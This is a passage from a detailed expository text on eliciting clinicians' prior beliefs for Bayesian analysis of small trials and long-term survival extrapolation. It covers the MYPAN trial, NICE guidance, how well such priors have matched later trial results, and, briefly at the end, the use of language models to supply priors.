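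This error rate assumes that mycophenolate is at the limit, which the experts thought unlikely, so a Bayesian might give it less weight. But even if the experts' prior is right, the trial would recommend mycophenolate only 62% of the time when it is acceptable. The team also considered unequal groups and found that, under the first day's prior, giving mycophenolate to 25 children and cyclophosphamide to 15 gave the best chance of correctly recommending mycophenolate, 55%. They kept the groups equal because they also wanted a good estimate for cyclophosphamide, which no one had tested in a randomised trial of these children.

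### Eleven children

MYPAN recruited from November 2014 to June 2019, and the trial registry's record, ISRCTN's *Mycophenolate mofetil versus cyclophosphamide for the induction of remission* (2014), lists 36 centres. The planners had expected about ten children a year but got between two and three. According to *Mycophenolate Mofetil Versus Cyclophosphamide for Remission Induction in Childhood Polyarteritis Nodosa*, which reports the results, four of the six children on mycophenolate and four of the five on cyclophosphamide reached remission within six months. The estimates developed as follows, with 90% intervals in brackets:

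| Remission rate | Experts alone | With MYCYC | With MYPAN's 11 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclophosphamide | 70% (30–91%) | 74% (51–86%) | 75% (57–86%) |
| Mycophenolate | 65% (21–90%) | 71% (45–85%) | 71% (51–83%) |

MYCYC, a trial in another disease with mostly adult patients, changed the estimates more than MYPAN did. The data from the 11 children in MYPAN mainly raised the lower end of each interval by six points.

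The investigators concluded that their results, "taken together with prior opinion", indicate similar remission rates on the two drugs. The wording is fair, but nearly all the support for similarity comes from the prior, which carried as much information as 48 patients per arm, while the trial had five or six. With a flat prior for each drug, the data from the 11 children would give roughly an even chance that the remission rate on mycophenolate is no more than ten percentage points lower. The 90% interval for the difference would run from about 45 points lower to 30 points higher.

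The trial also measured outcomes for which the experts had given no priors. Children on mycophenolate reached remission after a median of 7.1 weeks, compared with 17.6, and had better quality-of-life scores. However, the investigators linked two serious infections to the drug. No child relapsed within 18 months. These findings are weak evidence because they come from only 11 children, but there had been no randomised evidence in children before.

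Hampson and colleagues warned that such a trial can improve understanding but cannot replace a large one, and the final numbers support this. Even if we accept the prior, it and the trial together provide only as much information as about 54 patients per arm, roughly a tenth of the 513 that a conventional trial needed. A doctor choosing a treatment now can reasonably use the posterior, but it does not establish that mycophenolate is an adequate substitute.

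### Histograms by post

The childhood nephrotic syndrome trial compared the same two drugs in 70 children at 26 French centres. Its main outcome was whether a child went 24 months without a relapse. Thall and colleagues' *Bayesian treatment comparison using parametric mixture priors* describes how the team obtained its priors without an elicitation workshop. After an explanation at a planning meeting, each of the 17 physicians received an envelope with a questionnaire and 40 stickers, 20 for each drug. The physicians used the roulette method, arranging the stickers on a printed grid of possible response rates, and posted the grid back. Some did not use all their stickers, so the statisticians rescaled their histograms.

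The statisticians combined the fitted priors in a linear pool, without asking the physicians to agree. They tried weighting the physicians equally, by experience, or by how well their histograms matched the trial data. In simulations, the choice of weights made almost no difference.

Most of the individual curves carried as much information as data from 30 to 70 patients, while MYPAN's consensus on cyclophosphamide carried as much as data from five. Nephrotic syndrome is much more common than the disease studied in MYPAN, so these physicians had more experience. But they also worked alone, and nobody met them individually to explain how many patients their histograms represented. Pooling widened the combined prior where the physicians disagreed, which offset some of their confidence.

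The pooled prior could still outweigh the data. On average, the physicians expected mycophenolate to do better than cyclophosphamide. Thall and colleagues ran one set of simulated 70-patient trials in which the true response rate was 20% on mycophenolate and 40% on cyclophosphamide. The typical posterior estimates were about 26% and 35%, respectively, with a probability of about 60% that mycophenolate was no more than ten points worse. That probability is too low to persuade anyone that the drugs were equivalent, but the analysis would hide a difference large enough to matter to patients.

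To show this kind of influence, the statisticians recommend repeating the analysis with a grid of altered priors. In one direction, they move the prior for mycophenolate step by step towards the prior for cyclophosphamide, until the priors favour neither drug. In the other, they weaken both priors. Readers can then see how far they would have to depart from the physicians' opinions to change the conclusion. The grid is more informative than a single comparison with a flat prior, and it could be used in any small trial.

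### A trial large enough to overrule its experts

The Mycotic Ulcer Treatment Trial compared two kinds of eye drops, natamycin and voriconazole, for fungal infections of the cornea. Although the disease is hard to study, the trial enrolled 323 of a planned 368 patients, according to *The Mycotic Ulcer Treatment Trial*. Before the results were available, corneal specialists answered a questionnaire about which treatment they thought was better. *Expert Prior Elicitation and Bayesian Analysis of the Mycotic Ulcer Treatment Trial* (2013) puts their belief that natamycin was superior at 41.1%, so on balance they slightly favoured voriconazole.

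The trial found significantly better outcomes with natamycin, mainly in infections with *Fusarium* fungi. The prior could do little to change the result because the trial had hundreds of patients and the experts were not strongly committed to either drug, whereas in MYPAN the prior had to supply most of the evidence. An elicited prior is still useful in a trial of this size because it records what specialists believed, which shows whether the results should change their practice.

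### Seven drugs in one day

The Crohn's disease workshop on 11 November 2024 extended the MYPAN method to several treatments at once. Eleven gastroenterologists considered fistulas around the anus, a complication that affects about a quarter of patients with the disease. Only one drug, intravenous infliximab, had been tested in a full-scale trial designed for this complication. For the others, most of the evidence came from small subgroups of patients in trials of Crohn's disease generally.

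The experts agreed on a prior for fistula remission after one year on placebo, then on a prior for each drug's odds ratio against placebo. In the individual meetings, they started with infliximab because the organisers expected them to be most certain about it, and took the other drugs in random order. *Bayesian prior elicitation on the efficacy of medical therapies* gives the priors in the first two columns below. The last column follows from the normal priors for the log-odds ratios.

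| Treatment | Mean remission rate | 90% interval | Implied chance of beating placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 22% | 5–46% | – |
| Infliximab, intravenous | 58% | 9–96% | 81% |
| Infliximab, subcutaneous | 53% | 9–93% | 85% |
| Upadacitinib | 44% | 5–90% | 74% |
| Adalimumab | 39% | 6–82% | 80% |
| Anti-IL-23 drugs | 36% | 4–82% | 67% |
| Ustekinumab | 34% | 4–77% | 69% |
| Vedolizumab | 24% | 3–60% | 50% |

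Intravenous infliximab has the best evidence but the widest prior for its odds ratio, with a standard deviation of 2.20 on the log scale, compared with 0.64 for vedolizumab, the narrowest. The infliximab prior also implies a one-in-five chance that the drug is worse than placebo, which fits poorly with the experts' stated confidence in it. The prior's shape may explain this mismatch. An expert can be sure that a drug works but very unsure how well, and a normal curve wide enough to include very large benefits also extends below zero. GSK's facilitators avoided a similar problem by asking separately whether a drug worked at all.

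The organisers suggest that their placebo prior might reduce or even remove the need for placebo groups in future trials. The prior is a beta distribution with a = 2.16 and b = 7.57, so it carries about as much information as data from ten patients. It could justify a slightly smaller placebo group, but its interval, from 5% to 46%, is too wide for it to replace the group entirely.

### How common these methods are

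Other groups have copied the MYPAN format. *Prior elicitation of the efficacy and tolerability of Methotrexate and Mycophenolate Mofetil* describes an elicitation day held by doctors planning a trial of the two drugs for a childhood skin disease. Another group met in London for two days in October 2023 to plan a trial in childhood uveitis, an inflammation of the eye. Its timetable, in *Bayesian trial of adalimumab versus secukinumab for children with juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, allows 105 minutes for an introduction to Bayesian methods, 60 for the formal elicitation and 75 for the group to reach consensus.

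The review by Morgan and colleagues covers 41 publications, 14 of them on rare diseases. Twelve of those 14 reported training the experts, compared with 10 of the other 27. More than half of the 41 used some version of SHELF, and the review cites 16 that used the roulette method. In eight of the 14 rare-disease publications, the experts agreed on a prior, as in MYPAN. This was less common for other diseases, although the review's totals for consensus and mathematical pooling (12 and 17) do not match the numbers of publications it cites for each (13 and 10).

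These figures come from a small, incomplete sample. The researchers searched three databases and could read only publications that were free through their university. Some teams may also have trained their experts without reporting it, so the gap between rare and other diseases may partly reflect better reporting rather than more training.

Morgan and colleagues found no elicitation method designed specifically for rare diseases. Most of the studies did not consider repeating the exercise with a second group of experts, usually because there were too few specialists or too little money. No second panel has tested MYPAN's prior, so nobody knows whether another 15 specialists would also have expressed as much certainty about the difference between the drugs as a trial of 78 children could provide.

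## Heavily censored survival data

MYPAN's doctors could tell within six months whether a child had reached remission. Survival trials often take years, and even a large one may provide little information if most patients are still alive at the data cutoff. An elicited prior can help compare the treatments over the trial period, but analysts need expert opinion even more to predict survival beyond it.

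### Counting deaths instead of patients

As explained earlier, the variance of a log hazard is about one divided by the number of deaths, however many patients there are. A log hazard ratio is the difference between two log hazards, so its variance is the sum of theirs. If a trial has two equal arms and its d deaths split evenly between them, the variance of the log hazard ratio is about

2/d + 2/d = 4/d

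Suppose eight patients have died and the observed hazard ratio is 0.50. The variance of the log hazard ratio is 0.5 and the 95% interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.13 to 2.0, so the new treatment might prevent most deaths or double the death rate. The formula slightly underestimates the variance here, because with a ratio of 0.50 the deaths will not have split evenly between the two arms.

Suppose experts give a prior for the hazard ratio centred on 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. This prior carries about as much information as 44 deaths, even though its 95% interval, from 0.44 to 1.44, seems cautious. The figure of 44 comes from setting 4/d equal to the prior's variance, 0.09, and solving for d. A trial in which 4% of patients die would need 1,100 patients to observe that many deaths. The next table shows the results of combining this prior with an observed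 hazard ratio of 0.50 from trials with different numbers of deaths.

| Deaths | Data alone | With the prior | Weight on the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 (0.13–2.0) | 0.74 (0.43–1.28) | 85% |
| 40 | 0.50 (0.27–0.93) | 0.64 (0.42–0.98) | 53% |
| 200 | 0.50 (0.38–0.66) | 0.54 (0.42–0.70) | 18% |

With eight deaths, the combined estimate mostly reflects the experts' opinion. They started with a 77% probability that the new treatment lowers the death rate, and the trial raises it only to 86%. The trial could reach the lower rows of the table without recruiting more patients, because longer follow-up would record more deaths.

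### Why early data say little about later survival

Early censoring causes a bigger problem for extrapolation. If a trial follows a single group of 100 patients for one year and eight die, the analyst can estimate one-year survival fairly well, at 92%. The analyst also needs the shape parameter κ to predict ten-year survival with a Weibull curve.

When few patients have died and the rest are alive at the end of follow-up, the estimate of κ is roughly

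κ = d / Σ log(τ/t_i)

where τ is the length of follow-up and the t_i are the times of death. The patients who survived hardly affect it. The standard error of log κ is about 1/√d, so with eight deaths the 95% interval extends from half the estimate to twice the estimate. If the deaths were spread evenly over the year, κ is about 1, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.0.

| Shape κ | Expected deaths by six months | Alive at 1 year | Alive at 5 years | Alive at 10 years |
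|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 92% | 83% | 77% |
| 1 | 4 | 92% | 66% | 43% |
| 2 | 2 | 92% | 12% | under 0.1% |

Within the trial, the top and bottom curves never differ by more than about four deaths among 100 patients. Ten years later, most patients are alive under one curve and almost all are dead under the other. The true uncertainty is larger, because other families of curves would also fit the same eight deaths but extrapolate differently.

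An expert opinion about ten-year survival greatly narrows the range of plausible Weibull shapes. If one-year survival is 92% and experts are 95% sure that ten-year survival lies between 20% and 60%, the conversion described earlier turns those limits into shapes of about 1.3 and 0.8. A trial would need about 64 deaths in the first year to determine the shape as precisely. The trial measures early survival precisely, but early survival barely bears on survival at ten years. The ten-year prediction therefore rests almost entirely on the experts' wide range and the Weibull formula.

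### Putting an elicited survival proportion into a model

After a panel has given a distribution for S(T), the proportion of patients alive at a later time T, the analyst has to connect that distribution to the model's parameters, θ.

One way to use the experts' opinion about S(T), survival at time T, is to turn it into a prior on the model's parameters. In a Weibull model, λ = T / (−log S(T))^(1/κ), so the analyst can draw S(T) from the experts' distribution and κ from a separate prior, then calculate λ. In *Utilizing Expert Opinion to inform Extrapolation of Survival Models*, Cooney and White (2021) point out that this fails for the gamma distribution and for models with three or more parameters, unless the analyst writes special software.

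They add a term to the log-likelihood instead. If the experts' distribution for S(T) is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the log posterior is, apart from a constant,

log-likelihood − (S(T; θ) − m)²/(2s²) + log of a weak prior for θ

The middle term works like the quadratic penalty on a log-odds ratio, but applies to a survival proportion. It penalises values of θ for which the model's survival at T is far from m, and can be used with any model that can predict S(T). The accompanying CRAN package, *expertsurv*, can also use opinions about the difference in mean survival between two treatments.

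The added term does not reproduce the experts' distribution exactly. With a constant hazard θ, a flat prior on θ gives more weight to low values of S(T). If the experts' distribution is centred on 50% with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the combined prior is centred on about 48%. An analyst can correct for this, but the software's documentation describes the effect as typically very minor.

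A third method treats the opinions as artificial data. Cope, Ayers and colleagues, in *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival*, converted each expert's survival figures into the probability of dying in each interval after the trial. For each expert, they added these probabilities to the trial's death rates and fitted a curve to the whole series. They then combined the curves, which Cooney and White identify as a linear pool of posteriors.

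### Seven experts on a leukaemia treatment

Cope and colleagues studied tisagenlecleucel, a CAR-T therapy for children and young adults with a form of leukaemia that has returned or resisted treatment. In CAR-T therapy, a laboratory modifies a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. The main trial, ELIANA, had no control group and only 18 months of reported survival data.

In May 2017, seven specialists gave an upper limit, a lower limit and a most likely value for survival at two, three, four and five years. They first saw the trial's Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard estimate of survival over time from censored data. Six came from the trial's network, and the drug's maker, Novartis, funded the study.

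At a later meeting, held by anonymous web chat, the experts compared the two best-fitting models and unanimously preferred the Gompertz. In this model the hazard grows or shrinks by a constant percentage per unit of time. If it shrinks, the survival curve levels off, which suits a treatment that may cure some patients. Adding the experts' figures to the Gompertz model gave these estimates:

| Years after treatment | Estimated survival | 95% interval |
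|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.5% | 49.5–83.1% |
| 3 | 61.1% | 39.5–81.3% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 31.5–80.7% |
| 5 | 54.9% | 24.5–80.5% |

Without the experts' input, the same model gave similar central estimates but wider intervals. Even with their input, five-year survival remained very uncertain, with an interval from 24.5% to 80.5%. Later follow-up put two-year survival at 66%, but that was only six months beyond the data the experts had seen.

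Cooney and White reanalysed the study with longer follow-up from ELIANA and the experts' opinions about years four and five. On the trial data alone, a constant hazard gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. When the opinions were included, models that allow the hazard to fall did best, with the log-normal slightly ahead of the Gompertz.

Expert 2 may have had too much influence. Cooney and White calculated that this expert's opinion about survival at year five was equivalent to 263 patients, while the trial had 75. The opinions of five of the other experts were each equivalent to between 8 and 61 patients. Leaving Expert 2 out lowered predicted survival slightly and did not change the ranking of the models.

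The experts may also have misread the curve. A Kaplan–Meier curve stays flat when nobody dies, even if only a handful of patients remain under observation, so a long flat tail can look like evidence of a cure. Cope and colleagues cite a study in which only 11% of clinicians understood Kaplan–Meier curves and could interpret confidence intervals and statistical significance. They suggest cutting off the tail when few patients remain. Another option is to show two extreme curves, one assuming that every censored patient died when censored and one assuming that they all survived. This seems worthwhile, since an expert who overinterprets the tail will give a mistaken prior.

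### Six experts on a myeloma treatment

A second study examined ide-cel, a CAR-T therapy for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The ide-cel trial also had no control group, and median follow-up was 13.3 months. Six experts estimated survival at three, five and ten years, first individually and then as a group describing what an impartial observer would believe. The researchers fitted seven standard survival models with and without the group's judgements, which they included through an added term like Cooney and White's.

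| Years after treatment | Experts' individual most likely values | Seven models, trial data only | Seven models, with the group's judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25–35% | 11–39% | 29–33% |
| 5 | 5–20% | 0–25% | 5–17% |
| 10 | 0–5% | 0–11% | 0–6% |

These ranges show how far the models' central estimates differed, not the uncertainty within each model. At three years, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrank from 28 percentage points to four. This agreement isn't evidence that the forecast is right, because the researchers had pulled all seven models towards the same three opinions.

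The comparison does help to show which models can accommodate those opinions. Using the trial data alone, the Gompertz model predicted very low survival because the observed curve dropped near its end, where few patients remained. Adding the experts' figures largely removed the influence of that drop. The log-normal model could get close to the experts' figures only by falling below the observed curve during the trial, and an analyst could reasonably reject it for that reason.

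The analysis treated the judgements about years three, five and ten as separate pieces of information. But an expert who is too optimistic about year three will probably also be too optimistic about year five. Treating the second answer as independent makes the prior stronger than the expert's knowledge justifies. A joint distribution would avoid this but would be harder to elicit.

### One time point or several

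In NICE's Technical Support Document 26, Oakley and colleagues recommend eliciting fewer numerical judgements. The minimum is a distribution for survival at one time point and qualitative opinions about how the hazard might change. The document is advice to companies and reviewers, and NICE does not have to follow it.

The time point T should be late enough that experts have something to add. Just after the trial ends, anyone could extend the curve by eye, and the statistical models still agree. Much later, almost everyone may have died, or experts may refuse to guess. Oakley and colleagues suggest looking for a time between those extremes when plausible models disagree, and considering how much knowing S(T) would reduce uncertainty over the whole period the economic model covers. In their example, which uses data from a lung cancer trial in veterans, the models differ most just after 250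 days.

The analyst then uses the experts' answers to choose among models:

1. Fit several models to the trial data and discard those that fit badly.
2. Discard models whose hazards conflict with the experts' qualitative opinions.
3. Compare each remaining model's median and 90% interval for S(T) with the experts', and consider discarding models with little or no overlap.

If several models remain, the company should report the drug's cost-effectiveness under each. This procedure uses the elicited distribution to rule out models and involves no Bayesian updating. It is easier to explain than a combined model, but it does not produce a single distribution for the whole survival curve.

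Oakley and colleagues see little value in adding more time points by default. Once experts have judged ten-year survival, their answer for year 15 may only reflect how they think a smooth curve should look. But all six published elicitations in their review covered several quantities. For example, experts in a kidney disease study judged 20-year survival twice, first assuming that 40% of patients were alive at ten years and then assuming 70%.

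There is a good argument for asking about a second time point when experts know of something that happens in between. In the invented trial above, 92% of patients were alive at one year. If 40% are alive at ten years, five-year survival could be anything from 40% to 92%, and total years of life would differ greatly across that range. An expert who believes that relapses stop after year five knows something about how survival falls between one and ten years. A statement about the hazard may capture some of that knowledge, but an estimate of five-year survival would capture more.

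### The hazard checklist

Experts may know why a survival curve will bend even if they cannot say exactly what survival will be at a given time. Oakley and colleagues therefore recommend a structured discussion of the hazard after the trial. The facilitator begins with the death rates observed in successive periods of the trial, then uses national life tables to show how much of any later rise in the death rate would come from ageing alone.

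The experts first list everything that might increase the hazard, then everything that might reduce it. They consider the patients, the disease and the way the treatment works. For example, the frailest patients may die early and leave a healthier group behind, which lowers the hazard, while the hazard would rise if a drug's effect wore off. The experts also say whether each factor applies to both treatments or only one. Only after this do they say whether they expect a net rise or fall, and they may answer that either is possible. The recorder notes disagreements, which the group does not need to settle.

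Comparing a forecast with life tables can also show that it is impossible. In an example from the *expertsurv* documentation, an expert expects 40% of a group with a good prognosis to be alive after 20 years, compared with about 50% of the general population. A model that ignores ordinary mortality can match that opinion at year 20 and still predict better survival for the patients than for the general population by year 30.

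### Testing a constant hazard

A further optional step checks whether experts' numbers agree with what they have said about the hazard. The analyst chooses a time t* shortly before the data end and assumes that the hazard stays constant from then on. If that constant hazard is h,

S(T) = S(t*) × exp(−h(T − t*))

The trial provides uncertain estimates of S(t*) and h. The computer draws many values of each and calculates a 95% interval for S(T). In the lung cancer example, with a constant hazard from day 100, the interval for survival at day 250 is 4% to 23%.

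An expert who thinks survival could well exceed 23% must believe that the hazard will fall at some point after day 100. If the expert expects no such fall, one of the two opinions needs to change. Similarly, an expert who gives substantial probability to survival below 4% must think that the hazard could rise.

We can't infer anything about the hazard from an answer inside the interval, because the hazard could rise and then fall and still produce 15% survival. The facilitator has to explain this, or experts may think they should stay within the interval. For the same reason, experts see the interval only after giving their own judgements.

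The test is weak when deaths are few. In the invented trial with eight deaths among 100 patients, a constant hazard is compatible with ten-year survival from about 19% to 66%, so experts who answered 20% to 60% would get no feedback. Oakley and colleagues advise leaving the test out if no choice of t* gives a useful and reasonably stable interval.

### Counting the trial twice

The MYPAN facilitators reduced the risk of counting the MYCYC data twice by withholding the results at first. Most experts on a new drug, however, will already have seen its trial results, so their opinion about later survival is a posterior, even if the analyst calls it a prior. Oakley and colleagues warn that updating that opinion with data from the same trial counts the data twice.

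Suppose the experts in the hazard-ratio example start with the prior centred on 0.80, see the trial and update their opinion perfectly. The analyst then uses their updated opinion as a prior and adds the trial data again.

| Deaths | Trial counted once | Trial counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.74 (0.43–1.28) | 0.71 (0.43–1.17) |
| 40 | 0.64 (0.42–0.98) | 0.59 (0.42–0.84) |
| 200 | 0.54 (0.42–0.70) | 0.52 (0.44–0.63) |

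The mistake hardly changes the estimate when the trial has eight deaths, because it contains so little information, but with 40 deaths the mistake makes a borderline result look clear.

Using only experts who have not seen the trial results would solve the problem, but it would exclude many of the people who know most about the drug. Oakley and colleagues recommend accepting experts who have seen the data. They would exclude those who have seen a model's extrapolation, if enough others are available, because the curve could anchor their estimates.

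Another reply is to ask experts about conditional survival, as in the earlier method for keeping survival percentages coherent, but starting from the patients alive at the end of the trial. If 92% of patients in the invented trial survive the first year and experts expect 45% of those survivors to reach year ten, estimated ten-year survival is 0.92 × 0.45, or about 41%.

This removes the most obvious overlap, but the second number may still depend on the trial. An expert who has seen the death rate fall in the trial's last few months will probably expect more of the survivors to live a long time. Oakley and colleagues therefore doubt that analysts can simply assume independence. Cope and colleagues' conversion has the same strength and weakness, since their artificial data covered only the period after the trial but the experts had seen the trial's curve before answering.

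The ide-cel researchers knew that their experts had relied on the trial's curve, and described the experts' opinions as constraints on the model instead of priors. The overlap remains under either name, because the analysis still multiplies the likelihood of the trial data by a distribution based partly on those data.

Oakley and colleagues suggest a check for analysts who still want to combine the trial data and expert opinion in one model. If the experts had already taken the trial into account, adding it again should leave their distribution for S(T) unchanged, so any shift is a sign of double counting. Using the opinions only to filter models formally avoids double counting, but some dependence on the trial remains. Experts who extended the trial's trend by eye will tend to agree with a model that extends it by formula, so their agreement supports the model less than it appears to.

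### Use in NICE appraisals

Few companies have used these methods. Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues (2025), in *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*, examined 35 cancer drug appraisals that NICE published between October 2023 and October 2024. Four used structured elicitation for long-term survival. Of the other 31, 26 used less formal expert consultation and five had no outside check on the extrapolation, according to Oakley and colleagues' list of the same appraisals.

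Even when companies obtained distributions, they and other researchers mostly used them as a qualitative check on a separately fitted model. That wastes much of the effort, since experts can judge whether a model is plausible without quantifying their uncertainty. In two of the four appraisals, experts judged survival on only one treatment, and the company derived the other treatment's curve from a hazard ratio. Those forecasts depend on the disputed assumption that the ratio stays constant after the trial.

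Forsyth and colleagues also found only six published studies outside NICE that had used structured elicitation for long-term survival, one of which relied on a single expert. They concluded that current methods and reporting are "not fit for purpose". The evidence for poor reporting is stronger than the evidence for poor methods, because the reviewers could not see the appendices to the NICE submissions, where companies may have given more detail.

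Oakley and colleagues suspect that unfamiliarity explains the low uptake better than cost does, because companies already assemble panels of clinical advisers. They published their guide in March 2025, after the appraisals in the review came out, so the review's figures cannot show whether the guide has changed what companies do.

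## How accurate clinicians' priors have proved

A prior can be wrong in three ways. It may misrepresent what the expert believes, for instance because the expert misread the question. It may represent the belief accurately, but the expert may be badly calibrated, so that things they call unlikely happen often. Or the expert may be well calibrated but far from the truth in this case. Facilitators can catch a misrepresented belief by reading the prior back to the expert. They can judge calibration only from answers to many questions, and they can't tell how far a prior is from the truth until better data arrive.

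### Why one result proves little

A perfectly calibrated panel's 90% intervals miss the truth one time in ten. A miss is five times as likely from an overconfident panel whose 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, so one miss is moderate evidence of overconfidence. A single result is strong evidence against a prior only if the prior gave it almost no probability. A hit is even weaker evidence of good calibration than a miss is of overconfidence, because it is only 1.8 times as likely from the calibrated panel. The agreement between the fevipiprant experts' priors and the later trials is therefore weak evidence of how good such panels usually are. Over ten independent questions, though, the calibrated panel would miss four or more only about 1% of the time, and the overconfident one 83% of the time.

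A trial's result is also only an estimate. In MYPAN's cyclophosphamide group, four of five children went into remission, which is compatible with true remission rates from about 30% to 99%, so almost any prior would be consistent with that result.

Forecasts of single events are even harder to judge. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* raises the question of how to score a prediction that a patient has a 40% chance of surviving two weeks. Researchers usually average the Brier score over many forecasts. This score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

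In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, oncologists estimated survival for 102 patients with incurable cancer by imagining groups of similar patients. Half of the patients lived at least as long as the predicted median. Ten per cent died sooner than predicted for the worst tenth of such patients, and 17% outlived the prediction for the best tenth. The forecasts were therefore well calibrated, apart from slightly underestimating the chance of long survival, but they were imprecise because individual survival varied widely around them. The oncologists were forecasting for individual patients, which is a different skill from judging one's uncertainty about a population.

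### Survival estimates in NICE appraisals

Beale, Freeman and Porteous (2025), in *Why TSD26 Matters*, reviewed NICE appraisals of drugs for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer from 2020 to 2023, before the guide by Oakley and colleagues came out. Clinicians had informed the choice of survival curve in 44 of 49 appraisals, nearly always through telephone conferences or advisory boards. Only nine appraisals had both unredacted estimates and later trial data, and these nine gave 26 time points for overall or progression-free survival. The clinicians' estimates were within 5% of the trial's figure at 13 time points, too low at 12 and too high at one.

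If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least 12 of the 13 estimates would be too low about one time in 600. But estimates from one appraisal concern the same drug and often come from the same clinicians, so the 13 errors may be equivalent to only four or five independent ones. Companies may also be keener to publish long follow-up when patients have done well, which would make earlier estimates look pessimistic. If the pessimism is real, it matters to patients, because underestimating survival on a new drug makes the drug look like worse value.

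These estimates were single figures without distributions, so they cannot show whether the clinicians were overconfident. Beale and colleagues conclude that their results support structured elicitation, but they did not compare structured estimates with informal ones. The study therefore shows that the estimates could be improved, but not that structured elicitation would improve them.

### Forty-one experts on falls

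REFORM was a trial of a podiatry programme to prevent falls among older people. Jankovic (2018), in *Using Experts' Beliefs to Inform Public Policies in Health*, asked physiotherapists, geriatricians, nurses and others to predict its results using an online version of the roulette method. Forty-one gave priors for falls and 37 for fractures.

| Quantity | Average of experts' most likely values | Range of those values | Trial result (95% interval) |
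|---|---|---|---|
| Control patients who fall at least once | 24% | 3–73% | 58.5% (54–63%) |
| Fallers who fall more than five times | 20% | 0.1–81% | 9% (6–12%) |
| Falls that cause a fracture | 13% | 0.7–50% | 1.8% (1.0–2.7%) |
| Relative risk of falling with the programme | 0.87 | 0.11–9.9 | 0.92 (0.82–1.02) |

The experts greatly underestimated how many people fall and overestimated how often a fall breaks a bone. Clinicians may seldom hear about harmless falls, which would explain both errors. On average, they gave only 2.6% probability to the trial's 95% interval for the proportion who fell, compared with 8.5% under a uniform prior.

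Their average for the programme's effect looks much more accurate, but only because one expert thought a tenfold increase in risk was most likely. Without that expert, the average would be about 0.65, well below the trial's interval. Thirty-six of the 41 experts expected the programme to reduce the proportion of people who fell. The trial's estimate was also a reduction, but its interval included the possibility of no effect.

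Jankovic also tested whether the priors represented the experts' beliefs. The experts first said in words whether the effect would grow, fade or persist after the trial, and then gave a distribution for it. For 17 of the 41, the words and the distribution disagreed. An expert might, for example, say the effect would probably fade but give a distribution in which it probably grew. Twenty experts put more than 5% of their probability outside a range they had called plausible, and nine of them did so repeatedly. Some of the poor forecasts may therefore reflect trouble using the tool more than ignorance about falls. Many experts worked without a facilitator, so the study is better evidence about online questionnaires than about workshops such as SHELF's.

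### Expected treatment effects and trial results

Clinicians were also optimistic about steroids for bacterial corneal ulcers. In the Steroids for Corneal Ulcers Trial, 500 patients received antibiotics with either steroid drops or a placebo. Before the results were public, See, Srinivasan and colleagues gave questionnaires to doctors at meetings in Chicago and Madurai (*Prior Elicitation and Bayesian Analysis of the Steroids for Corneal Ulcers Trial*, 2012). The 112 ophthalmologists in the analysis expected steroids to improve vision by an average of 1.2 lines on an eye chart. The trial found a gain of 0.09 lines, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 lines worse to 0.85 lines better.

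The doctors' average estimate was too high, but they were not sure of it. The typical respondent's standard deviation was over one line and the pooled prior's was two, so a gain near zero was well within what they thought possible. Among the 112 doctors, the Indian and North American groups gave almost identical averages, so both were too high by about the same amount.

A prior can also be wrong when the experts have judged the available evidence sensibly. The 11 specialists in *Expert Prior Elicitation and Bayesian Analysis of the Mycotic Ulcer Treatment Trial* expected vision to be about half a line worse on natamycin than on voriconazole. Vision was actually 1.8 lines better on natamycin, just outside the group's 95% interval. Leaning slightly towards voriconazole was reasonable at the time, because an earlier exploratory trial, which included 54 comparable patients, had favoured it by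 1.7 lines.

*Bayesian Cohort and Cross-Sectional Analyses of the PINCER Trial* reports that the effects experts expected from a pharmacist-led programme to reduce medication errors were similar to those in the trial data. But the organisers had told the experts which effect sizes the trial could detect, and those figures may have anchored their estimates.

The best evidence of optimism comes from a long series of trials. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked lead investigators about trials they had just registered. Of those invited, 740 (17%) replied.

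| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result in favour of the treatment | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 104 |
| Full recruitment | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 281 |
| Completion on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 536 |

On the main result, the investigators scored no better than someone who always answered 50%. But when a successful trial was paired with an unsuccessful one, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher probability about three-quarters of the time. Each investigator made only one forecast of each kind, so the study measures the group's calibration and cannot identify which individuals were overconfident. A trial of an effective treatment can also miss statistical significance because the trial is small.

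Priors are not always optimistic. *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials* found that clinicians gave ongoing trials low probabilities of success, broadly in line with past reviews in which 5% to 18% of trials were positive. These clinicians seem to have learnt from the many failures in their field, but the comparison was with earlier trials, so it does not show that they could tell which ongoing trials would succeed.

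### Training and seniority

There is little evidence that more experienced clinicians give better priors. Among the ophthalmologists, neither specialist training nor the number of ulcers treated in the past year significantly affected the benefit they expected or the uncertainty they stated. Caseload also made no significant difference among the 11 fungal-ulcer specialists, but only a very large effect would have been detectable in a group that small.

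In the REFORM study, Jankovic scored each prior by its discrepancy from the trial's results, with lower scores being better. The six senior experts who had research experience, regular patient contact and knowledge of the relevant research averaged 2.43, against 2.72 for the other 35, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 20 experts with a senior role and regular patient contact, whatever their research background, averaged 2.52, against 2.89 for the other 21 (p = 0.019). This was one of many comparisons, so it is weak evidence for a small advantage. None of these studies randomly assigned people to be trained in elicitation, so they cannot show whether practice questions and feedback improve calibration.

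### Asking a language model

To save specialists' time, some statisticians have asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for priors. In the prompt, they typically describe the statistical model and the variables, tell the chatbot to act as an expert, and ask for a mean, a standard deviation and a justification.

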